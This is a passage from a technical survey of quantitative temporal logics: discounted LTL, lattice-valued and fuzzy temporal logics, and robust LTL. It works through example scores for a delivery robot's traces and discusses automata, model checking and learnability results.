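"And", "or" and "not" are still min, max and 1 − x. F_η and G_η come from U_η just as F and G come from U. With η(i) = λⁱ, written as a subscript λ, they have simple values on a label p:

- **F_λ p** is worth λⁿ if p first holds at position n, and 0 if p never holds.
- **G_λ p** is worth 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at position n, and 1 if p never fails.

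With λ = 0.9 for every operator, the robot's traces get these scores:

| Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| F d | 0.66 | 0.135 | 0.66 |
| G ¬w | 0.19 | 1 | 0.52 |
| G ¬w ∧ F d | 0.19 | 0.135 | 0.52 |
| FG ¬w | 0.73 | 1 | 0.52 |

B is the only trace that satisfies G ¬w ∧ F d in ordinary LTL, but it ranks last here because its first delivery is at position 19, which makes F d worth only 0.9¹⁹. C ranks first, even though it keeps returning to wet floor forever, because the value of G ¬w depends only on the first wet position, which is 7 in C. Replacing F d with GF d, the owner's original requirement, leaves the conjunction's score unchanged on all three traces.

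When operators are nested, the value depends on two delays. For FG ¬w, a dry stretch of length m that starts at position n is worth λⁿ(1 − λᵐ), and the formula's value is that of the best stretch. A is dry forever from position 3, which gives 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, while C's best stretch is its first seven positions, which gives 1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52. A therefore scores higher than C on FG ¬w but lower on G ¬w.

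The logic also keeps the ordinary operators, so the specifier can discount only some requirements. With an undiscounted G, the formula G ¬w ∧ F_0.9 d gives 0.135 to B and 0 to A and C. This formula is the better choice if a wet floor is never acceptable, but the learning results below apply only when every operator is discounted.

### Other logics with discounting

Mandrali's discounted LTL of 2012 adds up discounted values over the trace, so each repetition of an event contributes to the total. In the logic of Almagor and co-authors, the second delivery adds nothing to the value of F_λ d. Another difference, noted in *Discounting in LTL*, is that Mandrali discounts all the temporal operators, so her logic cannot express an ordinary "eventually". Her paper studies the logic's mathematical properties and does not cover algorithms.

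De Alfaro and co-authors brought discounting into verification in 2003 with a discounted μ-calculus, a logic built on fixed points, and could compute its values to any precision. In 2004 they discounted CTL, a branching-time logic whose formulas describe the tree of possible futures instead of a single trace. They wanted small changes in the model to cause only small changes in the values. Model checking for discounted CTL takes polynomial time, even with weighted averages, but the logic can express less.

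Littman and co-authors designed geometric LTL in 2017 to state objectives for reinforcement learning. Its operators expire after a random, geometrically distributed number of steps. Alur and colleagues object that the meaning of nested operators in this logic is unclear. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023) extends the discounted until operator to systems in which several agents choose strategies.

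### Why thresholds remain decidable

Discounted formulas can take infinitely many values, so the LTL[F] method of guessing the exact value of each subformula would need infinitely many states. *Discounting in LTL* solves the threshold problem with automata whose states are claims such as "F_0.9 d > 0.5".

After a position without a delivery, the claim "F_0.9 d > 0.5" becomes "F_0.9 d > 0.5/0.9", or about 0.56, for the rest of the trace. After seven such positions the required value would exceed 1, so the claim is false. The automaton therefore needs only seven versions of the claim. The claim "G_0.9 ¬w > 0.5" is true once the first seven positions have been dry, whatever happens later. Nakagawa and Hasuo call the time after which nothing can change the answer the event horizon.

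The connectives reduce a threshold claim about a formula to threshold claims about its subformulas. The minimum of two values exceeds t exactly when both do, the maximum exceeds t when at least one does, and 1 − x exceeds t when x is below 1 − t. Because values are never summed, the exact tests that are hard for discounted sums do not arise.

A claim with threshold 0 has no event horizon, since λⁿ is positive for every n. The automaton replaces "F_λ d > 0" with the ordinary formula F d. This replacement is wrong on some traces. If deliveries come at positions 1, 2, 4, 8, ..., F_λ d is positive at every position, but its values come arbitrarily close to 0 as the waits grow. GF_λ d, with an undiscounted G, therefore has value 0 although GF d holds. The replacement is correct on a trace that eventually repeats, because the waits are bounded. Such traces are enough for model checking, because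 every Büchi automaton that accepts anything accepts one of them.

For exponential discounting, model checking against a threshold v is PSPACE-complete, like LTL model checking. For synthesis, if some finite-state system keeps the value strictly above v on all its traces, the algorithm constructs one that is only guaranteed to keep the value at or above v.

### Averages and near-optimal traces

Adding the average ⊕ from LTL[F] breaks the method, because infinitely many pairs of values have an average above t, and a claim about the average no longer splits into finitely many claims about the parts. It also makes the logic strong enough to compare counters. On a trace that starts with n a's, the formula a U_η ¬a has value η(n). If m b's follow, a similar formula has value η(m). Averaging each of these values with the negation of the other, and taking the minimum of the two results, gives

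1/2 − |η(n) − η(m)|/2,

which is 1/2 exactly when n = m. With λ = 0.9, three a's and four b's give 0.46. A formula can thus check the record of a counter machine, and model checking becomes undecidable for every discounting function. Scaling with ∇ is still harmless, since it only changes the threshold.

As with the average-until, the proof depends on distinguishing 1/2 from values very close to it. For counter values of 100 and 101, the formula's value is below 1/2 by about one part in a million. Nakagawa and Hasuo's search can ignore such differences because it allows a margin of ε.

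Some margin is necessary even without ⊕, because there may be no best trace. Suppose the robot has one parcel left and can deliver it at any position. If it delivers at position n, the formula G_0.9 F d, with an undiscounted F, has value 1 − 0.9ⁿ⁺¹, because F d first fails at n + 1. Delivering later always raises the value, but a robot that never delivers gets 0. With a margin of 0.01, delivery at position 43 is good enough, although the specifier presumably wanted no delay at all.

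Without ⊕, a binary search over thresholds finds a near-optimal trace, and seven rounds of model checking are enough for a margin of 0.01. Adding ⊕ makes these threshold tests undecidable. Nakagawa and Hasuo instead translate the formula and the margin into an automaton whose states carry acceptance values between 0 and 1. As it reads the trace, the automaton multiplies together the discount factors that apply to each subformula and ignores events whose influence has become too small to matter. The algorithm then searches for the highest-valued state that a run can reach and keep returning to forever. The method works for any connectives that are monotone and continuous.

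The operator ⊕ can weigh one aim against another, as in F_0.9 d ⊕ G_0.9 ¬w. This formula gives A 0.42, B 0.57 and C 0.59, so B moves up to second place.

### Waiting for the best moment

Alur and colleagues maximise the expected value of a discounted formula in a Markov decision process. They discount every operator, including X, so X_λ q has value λ if q holds at position 1.

Their first example is G_λ p ∧ F_λ ¬p, which no trace can satisfy in ordinary LTL. The agent starts in a state where p holds and can leave at any time, after which p is false forever. Leaving after k steps scores min(1 − λᵏ, λᵏ). For λ = 0.99, the best choice is k = 69, which scores 0.4998 out of a maximum of 1. This is more than B scores for satisfying G ¬w ∧ F d at λ = 0.9, even though the specification here is contradictory. A middling score therefore does not show that the task was possible, and ruling out contradictions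 requires testing the undiscounted formula separately.

The policy also has to count the steps. The best waiting time is about log 0.5 / log λ, or 69 steps at λ = 0.99 and 693 at λ = 0.999. For a fixed λ, the counting takes only finite memory.

With two discount factors, finite memory may not be enough. The proof uses a small MDP, which we can describe as a robot waiting for a charger. Chance determines how many steps k₀ it waits. It then chooses how many steps k₁ to charge before it leaves for good to make a delivery. The specification asks for a long charge that starts early, and for an early delivery:

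F_λ₁ G_λ₂ charge ∧ F_λ₂ deliver, with λ₁ < λ₂.

The trace has the value

min(λ₁^k₀ · (1 − λ₂^k₁), λ₂^(k₀ + k₁)).

A longer charge raises the first term and lowers the second, so the best k₁ is close to the point where they are equal. With λ₁ = 0.8 and λ₂ = 0.9, the robot should charge for 7 steps after a wait of 1, for 13 after a wait of 10, and for 23 after a wait of 20. The wait lowers the first term faster than the second, so a longer wait requires a longer charge to balance them. Since every waiting time has positive probability, an optimal policy needs unbounded memory. If both factors are 0.9, the wait scales both terms equally and the best charge is always 7 steps.

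For every ε > 0, some finite-memory policy is within ε of the optimum. Alur and colleagues list as open the problem of computing an exactly optimal policy for a known MDP and a formula with mixed discount factors, and it appears to have remained open since 2023. Mixed factors alone do not make a problem undecidable. *Multi-objective discounted reward verification in graphs and MDPs* shows that an algorithm can decide which combinations of values are achievable for several discounted sums, each with its own factor. But this result does not cover the nested minima and maxima of discounted LTL.

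### From one discount factor to a reward machine

If all operators share the same λ, Alur and colleagues can translate the formula into a reward machine whose discounted total equals the formula's value. Each step's reward is between 0 and 1 − λ. A constant reward of 1 − λ has a discounted total of 1, so the rewards after the first n steps add at most λⁿ to the total.

They build the machine from the inside of the formula outwards:

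- **A label p.** The machine reads the first position. It pays 1 − λ at every step if p holds there, and 0 at every step otherwise.
- **Negation.** Each reward c becomes (1 − λ) − c, which turns a total of x into 1 − x.
- **Next.** The machine pays 0 for one step and then starts the machine for the subformula.
- **Or.** Two machines run side by side. The combined machine pays whatever keeps its total equal to the larger of their totals so far.
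- **And.** The same construction works with the smaller total.

For G ¬w, this gives a machine that pays 0.1 at every step before the first wet position, if λ = 0.9. For F d, it gives one that pays 0.1 at every step from the first delivery onwards. On trace A, the rewards are:

| Step | 0–1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 | 8 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬w | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F d | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
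| G ¬w ∧ F d | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.026 | 0 |

The combined machine's weights are 0 until the first delivery, because the F d machine has a total of 0 until then. The weight at step 7 raises the combined total to 0.19, the final total of the G ¬w machine. The discounted sum of the last row is therefore 0.19, as in the table of scores.

To compute these weights, the combined machine stores the gap between the two totals, which is their difference after n steps divided by λⁿ. Once the gap reaches 1 or −1, the machine with the smaller total can no longer overtake the other, and the combined machine follows only the one that determines the result. Only finitely many gaps occur, because each component machine eventually outputs a constant 0 or a constant 1 − λ. From then on, a gap strictly between −1 and 1 either stays at 0 or leaves this range within finitely many steps. In discounted-sum automata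 in general, the gaps may continue forever without repeating.

The gap also shows when one of the robot's requirements stops affecting the overall value. If the first seven positions are dry and bring no delivery, G ¬w is already guaranteed a value of at least 0.52, while F d can reach at most 0.48. The combined machine then drops G ¬w. After that, the robot can cross any amount of wet floor without losing value, and an optimal policy will do so if it speeds up the delivery by even a single step.

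The formula F φ is the infinite disjunction of φ now, φ from the next step, and so on. The machine for F φ starts a new copy of φ's machine at every step and keeps its total equal to the highest total among the copies. It discards copies that can no longer reach the highest total, and it stops starting new ones when that total is at least λⁿ, the most that a copy started at step n could reach. For FG ¬w at λ = 0.9, it stops starting copies after seven steps without w. The machine for until nests one such construction for the minimum inside another for the maximum.

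A standard method such as policy iteration finds an optimal policy in the product of this machine and the MDP, and the policy uses the machine's states as memory. If the transition probabilities are unknown, any reinforcement learning algorithm for discounted rewards can learn a policy on the product.

### What an agent can learn from finitely many steps

A learning algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, with probability at least 1 − p, its current policy is more than ε below the optimum on at most N steps. The bound N may depend on p, ε, the formula, and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

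No algorithm achieves this for LTL. The reason can be seen in an MDP from Alur and colleagues that has one safe state. Always repeating the safe action has value 1, and always repeating the risky one has value 0, however small its probability δ of leaving the safe state. Suppose the learner doesn't know which action is risky. For any proposed N, we can choose δ so small that the learner will probably see no exit even in a run many times longer than N steps. Its observations are then the same whichever action is risky, and no policy is close to optimal in both cases.

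With discounting, staying in the safe state for k steps is worth 1 − λᵏ. If λ = 0.9 and δ = 0.001, always choosing the wrong action has an expected value of about 0.991, so the mistake lowers the value by less than 0.01. If δ is large, the loss is greater, but exits soon reveal the mistake. Discounting limits the loss less as λ approaches 1, and at λ = 0.99 the same mistake lowers the value by 0.09.

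Alur and colleagues prove that every formula whose operators are all discounted has a PAC algorithm, even if the factors differ. If λ is the largest factor, two traces that agree up to position T differ in value by at most about λᵀ. The algorithm chooses T so that this is at most ε, records all labels up to T, and gives the formula's value as a single reward at the end. Existing PAC methods for a fixed number of steps then apply. The definition does not limit how fast N grows, and the number of possible records can be huge. For λ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, T is 22. With two labels, each position has four possibilities, which gives more than 17 trillion possible records. Formulas with a single factor avoid this because the reward machine stores only the necessary information about the past.

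Other ways around the impossibility result have their own drawbacks. LTL becomes PAC learnable if the learner knows the smallest nonzero transition probability. Another option is a logic for finite traces with a fixed number of steps, but GF p and FG p then both mean only that p holds at the last position.

A third approach keeps the Boolean formula and discounts only the rewards for making progress towards satisfying it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* proves, under an additional assumption, that the rewards and discount factor can be chosen so that an optimal policy also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. Alur and colleagues point out that the parameters in such reductions depend on the unknown transition probabilities. *DeepLTL* (2024), which trains one policy for many LTL formulas, also discounts rewards for reaching accepting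 states of an automaton, which favours policies that satisfy a formula quickly. It leaves open how this preference relates to the values of discounted LTL.

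## Lattice-valued and fuzzy temporal logics

The values so far have all been numbers, so any two traces were either equal in value or one was better. But truth values don't have to be numbers. If the robot's camera fails for a moment, it may be unclear whether the floor was wet, so "unknown" is a useful truth value. If the robot has a floor sensor and a camera, "wet according to the sensor only" and "wet according to the camera only" can also be truth values, and neither is truer than the other.

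### Truth values in a lattice

A lattice is a set with an order ≤ in which every two elements x and y have a greatest lower bound, the meet x ⊓ y, and a least upper bound, the join x ⊔ y. Some elements may be incomparable, meaning that neither is ≤ the other. Here are two small lattices:

- **Three values.** These are 0 (false), ½ (unknown) and 1 (true), in that order. The meet is the minimum and the join is the maximum.
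- **Two experts.** The values are (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), where each expert supplies one entry. One pair is ≤ another if this holds in both entries, so (1,0) and (0,1) are incomparable. Their meet is (0,0) and their join is (1,1).

Both lattices are De Morgan algebras. In such a lattice, meet and join distribute over each other, and every element x has a complement ¬x such that ¬¬x = x and De Morgan's laws hold. It follows that x ≤ y implies ¬y ≤ ¬x. The complement of ½ is ½. With two experts, the complement negates each expert's verdict separately, so ¬(1,0) = (0,1).

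To evaluate an LTL formula, we give each label a lattice value at each position and read "and" as meet, "or" as join and "not" as complement. The temporal operators work as in LTL[F], with meets in place of minima and infima and joins in place of suprema. Gφ, for example, is the meet of φ's values over all positions. Suppose there is doubt about the only wet position on trace A, position 2:

| Formula on trace A | Nobody knows if 2 is wet | Sensor: dry; camera: wet |
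|---|---|---|
| G ¬w | ½ | (1,0) |
| ¬w U d | ½ | (1,0) |
| FG ¬w | 1 | (1,1) |

The doubt doesn't affect FG ¬w, because the floor is certainly dry from position 3 onward. But the method can return "unknown" even when the answer is clear. If w is ½, then w ∨ ¬w is also ½, although it is true whether the floor is wet or not.

With more than two experts, we can use sets of experts as truth values, with intersection as meet and union as join. *Multi-Valued Reasoning about Reactive Systems* (Kupferman, 2022) gives the example G(req → F(grant ∨ ack)). Its value is the set of experts who, for every request they see, also see a later grant or acknowledgement. On a linear scale from 0 to 4, the same formula has value at least 3 if every request with value at least 2 eventually gets a grant or acknowledgement with value at least 3.

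### One Boolean check per join-irreducible element

Chechik and co-authors developed model checking for such values. *Multi-Valued Symbolic Model-Checking* presents it as a way to analyse models with missing information or contradictory information from several sources. Their tool XChek takes a model and a property in a multi-valued version of the branching-time logic CTL. According to the *xchek user manual*, XChek returns the degree to which the model satisfies the property, for any finite De Morgan algebra.

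We can also get this degree from an ordinary model checker, as Bruns and Godefroid, in *Model Checking with Multi-Valued Logics*, show. Their reduction uses the join-irreducible elements, which are those that are neither the bottom element nor the join of two other elements. In the three-valued lattice, these are ½ and 1. With two experts, they are (1,0) and (0,1). The reduction has three steps:

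1. Move all negations inward until they apply only to labels, and replace each ¬p with a new label whose value is the complement of p's.
2. For each join-irreducible element x, build an ordinary model in which a label is true wherever its value is at least x.
3. Check the formula in each of these models. Its value is the join of all x for which it holds.

This works because a meet is at least x exactly when both of its parts are. It also requires that whenever a join is at least x, at least one of its parts is too, which is guaranteed only if x is join-irreducible. For instance, (1,0) ⊔ (0,1) = (1,1), although neither part is at least (1,1).

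With two experts, the method checks the formula once for each expert. With three values, every unknown label is false in the pessimistic model for x = 1 and true in the optimistic model for x = ½. When w is unknown, the new label for ¬w is unknown too, so both are false in the pessimistic model and w ∨ ¬w gets only ½.

The reduction needs at most one check per join-irreducible element, and each check takes as much computation as ordinary model checking. With ten experts, there are 1,024 truth values, but ten checks are enough. On a linear scale with 1,024 values, every value except the lowest is join-irreducible, but binary search reduces the number of checks to ten. Bruns and Godefroid also give a direct algorithm that computes with lattice values. This algorithm can do more of its work on demand, while the reduction benefits from every improvement in existing tools.

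The method applies to LTL, CTL and the more expressive modal μ-calculus. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) interprets ATL\*, a logic about what groups of agents can achieve, over the same kind of lattice.

### Lattice automata

Kupferman and Lustig, in *Lattice Automata*, replace the weights of a weighted automaton with lattice elements. The value of a run on a finite trace is the meet of the values of its initial state, its transitions and its final state. The value of the trace is the join over all its runs. On an infinite trace, every state has an acceptance value, and the last part of the meet becomes

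⊓ over i ≥ 0 of (⊔ over j ≥ i of the acceptance value of the run's state at j).

With the values 0 and 1, this is the Büchi condition.

Unlike min-plus automata, lattice automata on finite traces always have a deterministic equivalent. Each state of the deterministic automaton records, for every original state, the join of the values with which runs can reach it. With n original states and m lattice elements, the deterministic automaton has at most mⁿ states. Kupferman and Lustig prove that this bound is tight.

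Complementation takes fewer states than determinization, even though the obvious method determinizes first. If we complement every value in the automaton and exchange meet and join, we get the complement of the original function, but in a form that takes the meet over all runs. Converting this back into the usual form takes 2ⁿ states, whatever the size of the lattice. On infinite traces, Kupferman and Lustig split the automaton into ordinary Büchi automata, complement each one, and combine the results. This takes 2^O(n log n) states, again regardless of the size of the lattice. Model checking for their lattice version of LTL is PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTL.

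### Requirements without an exchange rate

Lattice LTL also allows lattice elements as constants in formulas, so a formula can show which requirements a trace meets. Let the truth values be the subsets of {1, 2, 3}, let ordinary labels have the value ∅ or {1, 2, 3}, and let D₅ again mean "a delivery now or within the next four steps". The formula

(G ¬w ∧ {1}) ∨ (FG ¬w ∧ {2}) ∨ (G D₅ ∧ {3})

has the value {2, 3} on A, {1, 2} on B and {3} on C. A ranks above C because it meets every requirement that C meets and one more. B is incomparable with both.

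When we combined the same requirements in LTL[F], A ranked above B with a constant of 0.6 but below B with a constant of 0.4. With the lattice, the robot's owner need not choose such a constant or decide how many deliveries a dry floor is worth. A wet floor always shows in the value, which then lacks the element 1 however many deliveries there are.

The drawback is that there may be no best trace. Kupferman and Lustig define the emptiness value of an automaton as the join of the values of all traces, and point out that there may be no single trace that attains it. If the robot could produce only A, B and C, this join would be {1, 2, 3}, but each trace fails at least one requirement. The owner can still set a threshold, such as "at least {2}", which accepts A and B and rejects C.

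Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a single number, so a threshold isn't enough for a learner to choose between A and B. Any numbering that respects the lattice order puts A above C, but B can come first, last or in between. Choosing a numbering therefore reintroduces the exchange rate. Adalat and Belardinelli can use truth values directly as rewards because theirs are numbers from 0 to 1, with minimum for "and" and maximum for "or". This still assumes a common scale, because the minimum of a dryness of 0.8 and a punctuality of 0.7 is meaningful only if the two degrees are comparable.

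### Four fuzzy logics

The interval from 0 to 1 is a lattice, with minimum as meet and maximum as join. Adding the complement 1 − x gives Zadeh's fuzzy logic. The reduction to Boolean checks still works in this infinite lattice, because a finite model and a formula together involve only finitely many values.

A fuzzy degree measures how true a vague statement is, while a probability measures how likely a statement is to be true. Frigeri, Pasquale and Spoletini (2012), in *Fuzzy Time in LTL*, compare two statements about a power grid. "There will be an outage tomorrow" is uncertain today, but tomorrow it will be either true or false. "The number of outages will be low" is vague, and can be true to an intermediate degree even when everyone knows the number.

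Fuzzy logics differ in how they combine degrees:

| Logic | x and y | x or y | not x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zadeh | min(x, y) | max(x, y) | 1 − x |
| Gödel | min(x, y) | max(x, y) | 1 if x = 0, otherwise 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(x + y − 1, 0) | min(x + y, 1) | 1 − x |
| Product | xy | x + y − xy | 1 if x = 0, otherwise 0 |

Names for these semantics vary between authors. *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "Gödel semantics" for Zadeh's connectives and combines the product with the negation 1 − x.

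In each of these logics, we can define "always p" as the limit of the conjunction of p over longer and longer prefixes. The limit exists because adding another position never raises a conjunction. Suppose that the wet positions on the robot's traces are only slightly damp, so that the label "dry" has degree 0.9 there and 1 everywhere else. "Always dry" then has these values:

| Conjunction | A, forever | C, first 50 positions | C, first 100 positions | C, forever |
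|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (Zadeh, Gödel) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Product | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0 |

With the minimum, one damp position lowers the value as much as infinitely many, so A and C tie. Łukasiewicz conjunction adds up the shortfalls from 1 and reaches 0 when they total 1, which happens on C at the tenth damp position. The product stays positive after any finite number of damp positions but tends to 0 on C.

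For an infinite "always" to be positive under the product, every value must be positive and their shortfalls from 1 must have a finite sum. The values 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … approach 1, but the product of the first n of them is 1/(n + 1), which tends to 0. The values 3/4, 8/9, 15/16, … approach 1 faster, and their infinite product is 1/2. A robot whose floor always has dryness 0.999 gets 0, so the product is not very informative about a system that runs forever with a constant small imperfection.

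The choice of negation also changes the value of a formula. If a damp floor has wetness 0.1, Zadeh's logic gives "always not wet" the value 0.9 on A. Gödel logic and product logic give it 0, because their negation maps every positive value to 0.

"Eventually" has the opposite problem under Łukasiewicz and product logic, where weak evidence accumulates. If a sensor reports a delivery to degree 0.1 at every position, "eventually d" reaches 1 after ten positions in Łukasiewicz logic and tends to 1 in product logic, even if the robot never delivers anything.

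Under these two conjunctions, formulas that are equivalent in LTL can have different values. For example, joining a formula of value 0.5 to itself with "and" gives 0.25 under the product and 0 under Łukasiewicz conjunction. "And" also no longer distributes over "or", so the reduction to Boolean checks fails. Andreoni and colleagues prove that the usual definitions of the temporal operators in terms of each other all hold only with minimum and maximum. Under the other two, for example, "weak until", which allows the awaited event never to happen, needs its own definition.

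Andreoni and colleagues use these logics to train image classifiers on finite sequences of images. The training data show whether each sequence satisfies a temporal formula, but don't label the individual images. The classifier's predictions give the image labels fuzzy values, and the resulting value of the formula provides the training signal. They find that the choice of connectives significantly affects prediction. Evaluating the formula directly avoids building a potentially huge automaton. Their method predicts about as well as a leading probabilistic method and scales much better.

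### "Soon" and "almost always"

Lamine and Kabanza applied fuzzy temporal logic to robot monitoring in 2000. They kept the LTL operators and replaced the Boolean connectives with Zadeh's. Frigeri and colleagues object that this makes the labels vague but leaves time exact. "Always" still takes the lowest value over time, so even a few brief violations in a long period lower the result, and no operator means "soon".

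Their own logic adds a penalty function η, which starts at η(0) = 1 and falls to 0 after finitely many steps. For the robot, let η be 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and then 0. The main new operators are:

- **Soon φ.** φ counts fully at the next position, and then with weights 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 at the three after that. The fuzzy "or" combines the results.
- **Within t.** φ counts fully up to position t and with falling weights afterwards.
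- **Lasts t.** φ should hold from now to position t. If we stop checking j steps early, we multiply the result by η(j), and we choose the j that gives the highest value.
- **Almost always φ.** We may ignore j positions, again at the cost of a factor η(j), and we choose the positions and the j that give the highest value.

With ordinary yes-or-no labels, the robot's traces get these values:

| Formula | A | B | C |
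|---|---|---|---|
| Soon d | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| ¬w lasts 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Almost always ¬w | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

"Almost always" ranks A well above C, while discounted G ranks C above A. But "almost always" depends on the number of exceptions, not their frequency, so with this η, a robot that stands on wet floor four times in a million steps gets 0, the same as C.

The bounded version of "almost always" can also rise as the period gets longer. Frigeri and colleagues give an example with the values 0.1, 0.2, 1 and 0.1 for p and the penalties 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. Over the first two positions, "almost always p" is 0.1. Over the first three, it is 0.3, because we can ignore both low values and keep only the 1. Adding the fourth position brings it back to 0.1. (The paper prints 0.06, but ignoring nothing already gives 0.1.)

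When labels are yes-or-no and "or" is interpreted as maximum, LTL[F] can already express these operators. For example, "soon d" is X d ∨ ∇_0.8 XX d ∨ ∇_0.5 XXX d ∨ ∇_0.2 XXXX d. LTL can express "at most one wet position", and ∇ can scale its value by 0.8. The algorithms for LTL[F] therefore apply, although the translated formulas can be much longer.

Recent work grades other parts of the model. *Possibilistic Computation Tree Logic over Finitely-Valued Kripke Structures* (2025) studies a branching-time logic based on degrees of possibility, which combine by taking the maximum, whereas probabilities add. It proves that the logic is decidable and gives a complete set of axioms. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) attaches a degree of preference to whole paths, for cases where people can demonstrate the behaviour they want but would struggle to specify it by hand. It presents, as a proof of concept,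 a model-checking algorithm for hybrid automata, which combine discrete states with continuous change. The algorithm works only under restrictive assumptions.

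## Grading violations: robust LTL and frequency operators

The logics described so far get their intermediate values from something the specifier adds to LTL, such as functions, discount factors or graded labels. Robust LTL (rLTL) uses only ordinary LTL formulas and yes-or-no labels. It grades a violation of "always p" by whether p fails finitely often, infinitely often or at every position. Frequency operators instead measure the proportion of positions at which p holds.

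### Five truth values

Paulo Tabuada and Daniel Neider introduced rLTL in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*. In rLTL, G p takes one of five values, each written as four bits. The bits are the ordinary truth values of G p, FG p, GF p and F p, in that order.

| Value of G p | Positions where p holds |
|---|---|
| 1111 | all |
| 0111 | all but finitely many |
| 0011 | infinitely many, but p also fails infinitely often |
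| 0001 | at least one, but only finitely many |
| 0000 | none |

Each of the four formulas implies the next, so no other combinations of bits can occur, and the values are linearly ordered from 1111 down to 0000. For G ¬w, trace B gets 1111, A gets 0111 and C gets 0011.

The ordinary G depends only on whether p ever fails, not on where, so we need only count the positions where p holds and those where it fails. Tabuada and Neider classify each count as zero, finite but positive, or infinite. An infinite trace must have at least one infinite count, so only five of the nine combinations are possible, which is why there are exactly five values.

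Anevlavis, Philippe and colleagues (2021) give a second justification in *Being correct is not enough*. The four bits correspond to four standard classes of temporal property, which require a condition to hold on every finite prefix, on all but finitely many, on infinitely many, or on at least one.

### How the operators combine values

A label has the value 1111 or 0000. The other operators work as follows:

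- **And, or.** These take the minimum and the maximum.
- **Not φ.** This is 0000 if φ has the value 1111, and 1111 otherwise, because the four lower values are all degrees of falsehood.
- **φ → ψ.** This is 1111 if the value of φ is at most that of ψ. Otherwise it is the value of ψ.
- **X, F and U.** Each applies the ordinary operator to every bit separately.
- **G φ.** This applies G to the first bit of φ, FG to the second, GF to the third and F to the fourth.

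Interpreting "and" as the minimum fits the meaning of the values. If p and q each fail finitely often, then p ∧ q also fails only finitely often, so G p ∧ G q should get 0111, just as G p and G q do. Any other standard fuzzy conjunction would give some pairs of values a result lower than either value.

The first three bits of GF d are all 1 if d holds infinitely often and all 0 otherwise, so GF d can only have the values 1111, 0001 and 0000. It is 1111 on all three traces, so the owner's formula G ¬w ∧ GF d has the same values as G ¬w and ranks B first, A second and C third. A robot that stays dry but stops delivering after a week gets 0001, which is worse than C's value.

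Formulas that are equivalent in LTL, such as G ¬w and ¬F w, can have different values in rLTL. On trace A, G ¬w has value 0111, but F w has value 1111, so ¬F w has value 0000. A specifier who writes "never wet" as ¬F w therefore loses the grading.

Until has the same limitation. If p and q are labels or negated labels, p U q can only be 1111 or 0000, and ¬w U d gets 0000 on trace A. Anevlavis and colleagues obtain an intermediate value by splitting p U q into F q ∧ (q R (q ∨ p)). The release operator R requires its right-hand side to hold up to and including the first position where its left-hand side holds, or forever if there is no such position. The split formula gives A the value 0111 because a delivery comes, but after a wet position.

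For the pickup requirement G(r → F g), Anevlavis and colleagues point out that the lower values match well-known fairness conditions. For instance, the value is at least 0111 exactly when infinitely many requests imply infinitely many confirmations. But a robot that stops confirming requests still gets 0011 if requests keep coming with gaps between them, because r → F g holds at every position without a request.

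### When an assumption fails

Tabuada and Neider designed the implication in robust LTL for specifications of the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the system guarantees ψ". In LTL, one breach of an assumption G p makes the implication true, so the system may then do anything. They wanted a small breach of the assumption to excuse at most a small breach of the guarantee.

Suppose the robot avoids wet floor with the help of a map that the cleaners update, and the label m marks positions at which the map is correct. The specification is G m → G ¬w. Its value depends on how often the map is wrong:

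| Map wrong | Value of G m | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 1111 | 0111 | 1111 | 0011 |
| at position 1 only | 0111 | 1111 | 1111 | 0011 |
| at positions 6, 16, 26 and so on | 0011 | 1111 | 1111 | 1111 |

In the second row, LTL would accept all three traces. With rLTL, the single mistake in the map excuses A's single wet position, but not C, which returns to wet floor infinitely often. C's value of 0011 also shows that the robot still reaches infinitely many dry positions.

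The specifier has to write the implication G m → G ¬w with the arrow, because ¬G m ∨ G ¬w is not equivalent to it in rLTL. If the map is wrong at least once, ¬G m has the value 1111, so the disjunction accepts the trace whatever w does, as in LTL. The two forms agree if the assumption contains neither G nor R.

"Small" refers only to the five classes, so one mistake in the map would permit any finite number of wet positions, even a million. The minimum also doesn't distinguish one broken assumption from ten broken in the same way. Other definitions of robustness count violations, but according to Tabuada and Neider, several require the designer to supply error functions or costs.

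Later work applies the same implication to other logics. *Robust Computation Tree Logic* (2022) uses it for branching time, and *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2023) uses it for the strategies of groups of agents. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) gives the example of a requirement that if an assumption a always holds with probability at least 0.9, then a guarantee g always holds with probability at least 0.95. If the implication has the value 1111 and a holds at all but finitely many positions with probability at least 0.9, then g also holds at all but finitely many positions with probability at least 0.95.

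### Verification and monitoring

We can translate every rLTL formula into four LTL formulas, one for each bit, so everything decidable for LTL is decidable for rLTL. The translation can be exponentially long when written out. Tabuada and Neider avoid writing it out by building an automaton directly. For a formula with n distinct subformulas, the automaton has on the order of 5ⁿ states, compared with 2ⁿ for LTL. Synthesis takes doubly exponential time in both logics.

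Anevlavis and colleagues reduce the bound to 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ3ᵏ, where k is the number of subformulas that begin with G or have R as their main operator. They require the assumption of every implication to contain no G or R, except that one outermost implication may have any assumption. More than 95 per cent of the formulas in the Büchi Store, a public collection, meet this condition when read as rLTL.

To find the value that a system guarantees on all its traces, their algorithm checks the weakest bit first. For G ¬w, it checks F ¬w, then GF ¬w, FG ¬w and G ¬w, and stops at the first failure. This order is useful for implications. G p → G q is at least 0111 only if all of these hold:

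(FG p → FG q) ∧ (GF p → GF q) ∧ (F p → F q).

The algorithm has already checked the other two conjuncts when it reaches FG, so it needs only a small automaton for the remaining one. The formula G p → G q has five subformulas, two of which begin with G. Up to constant factors, the bounds for it are 72 states with this method, 3,125 with the direct construction, and 32,768 when checking the whole conjunction at once, compared with 32 for LTL.

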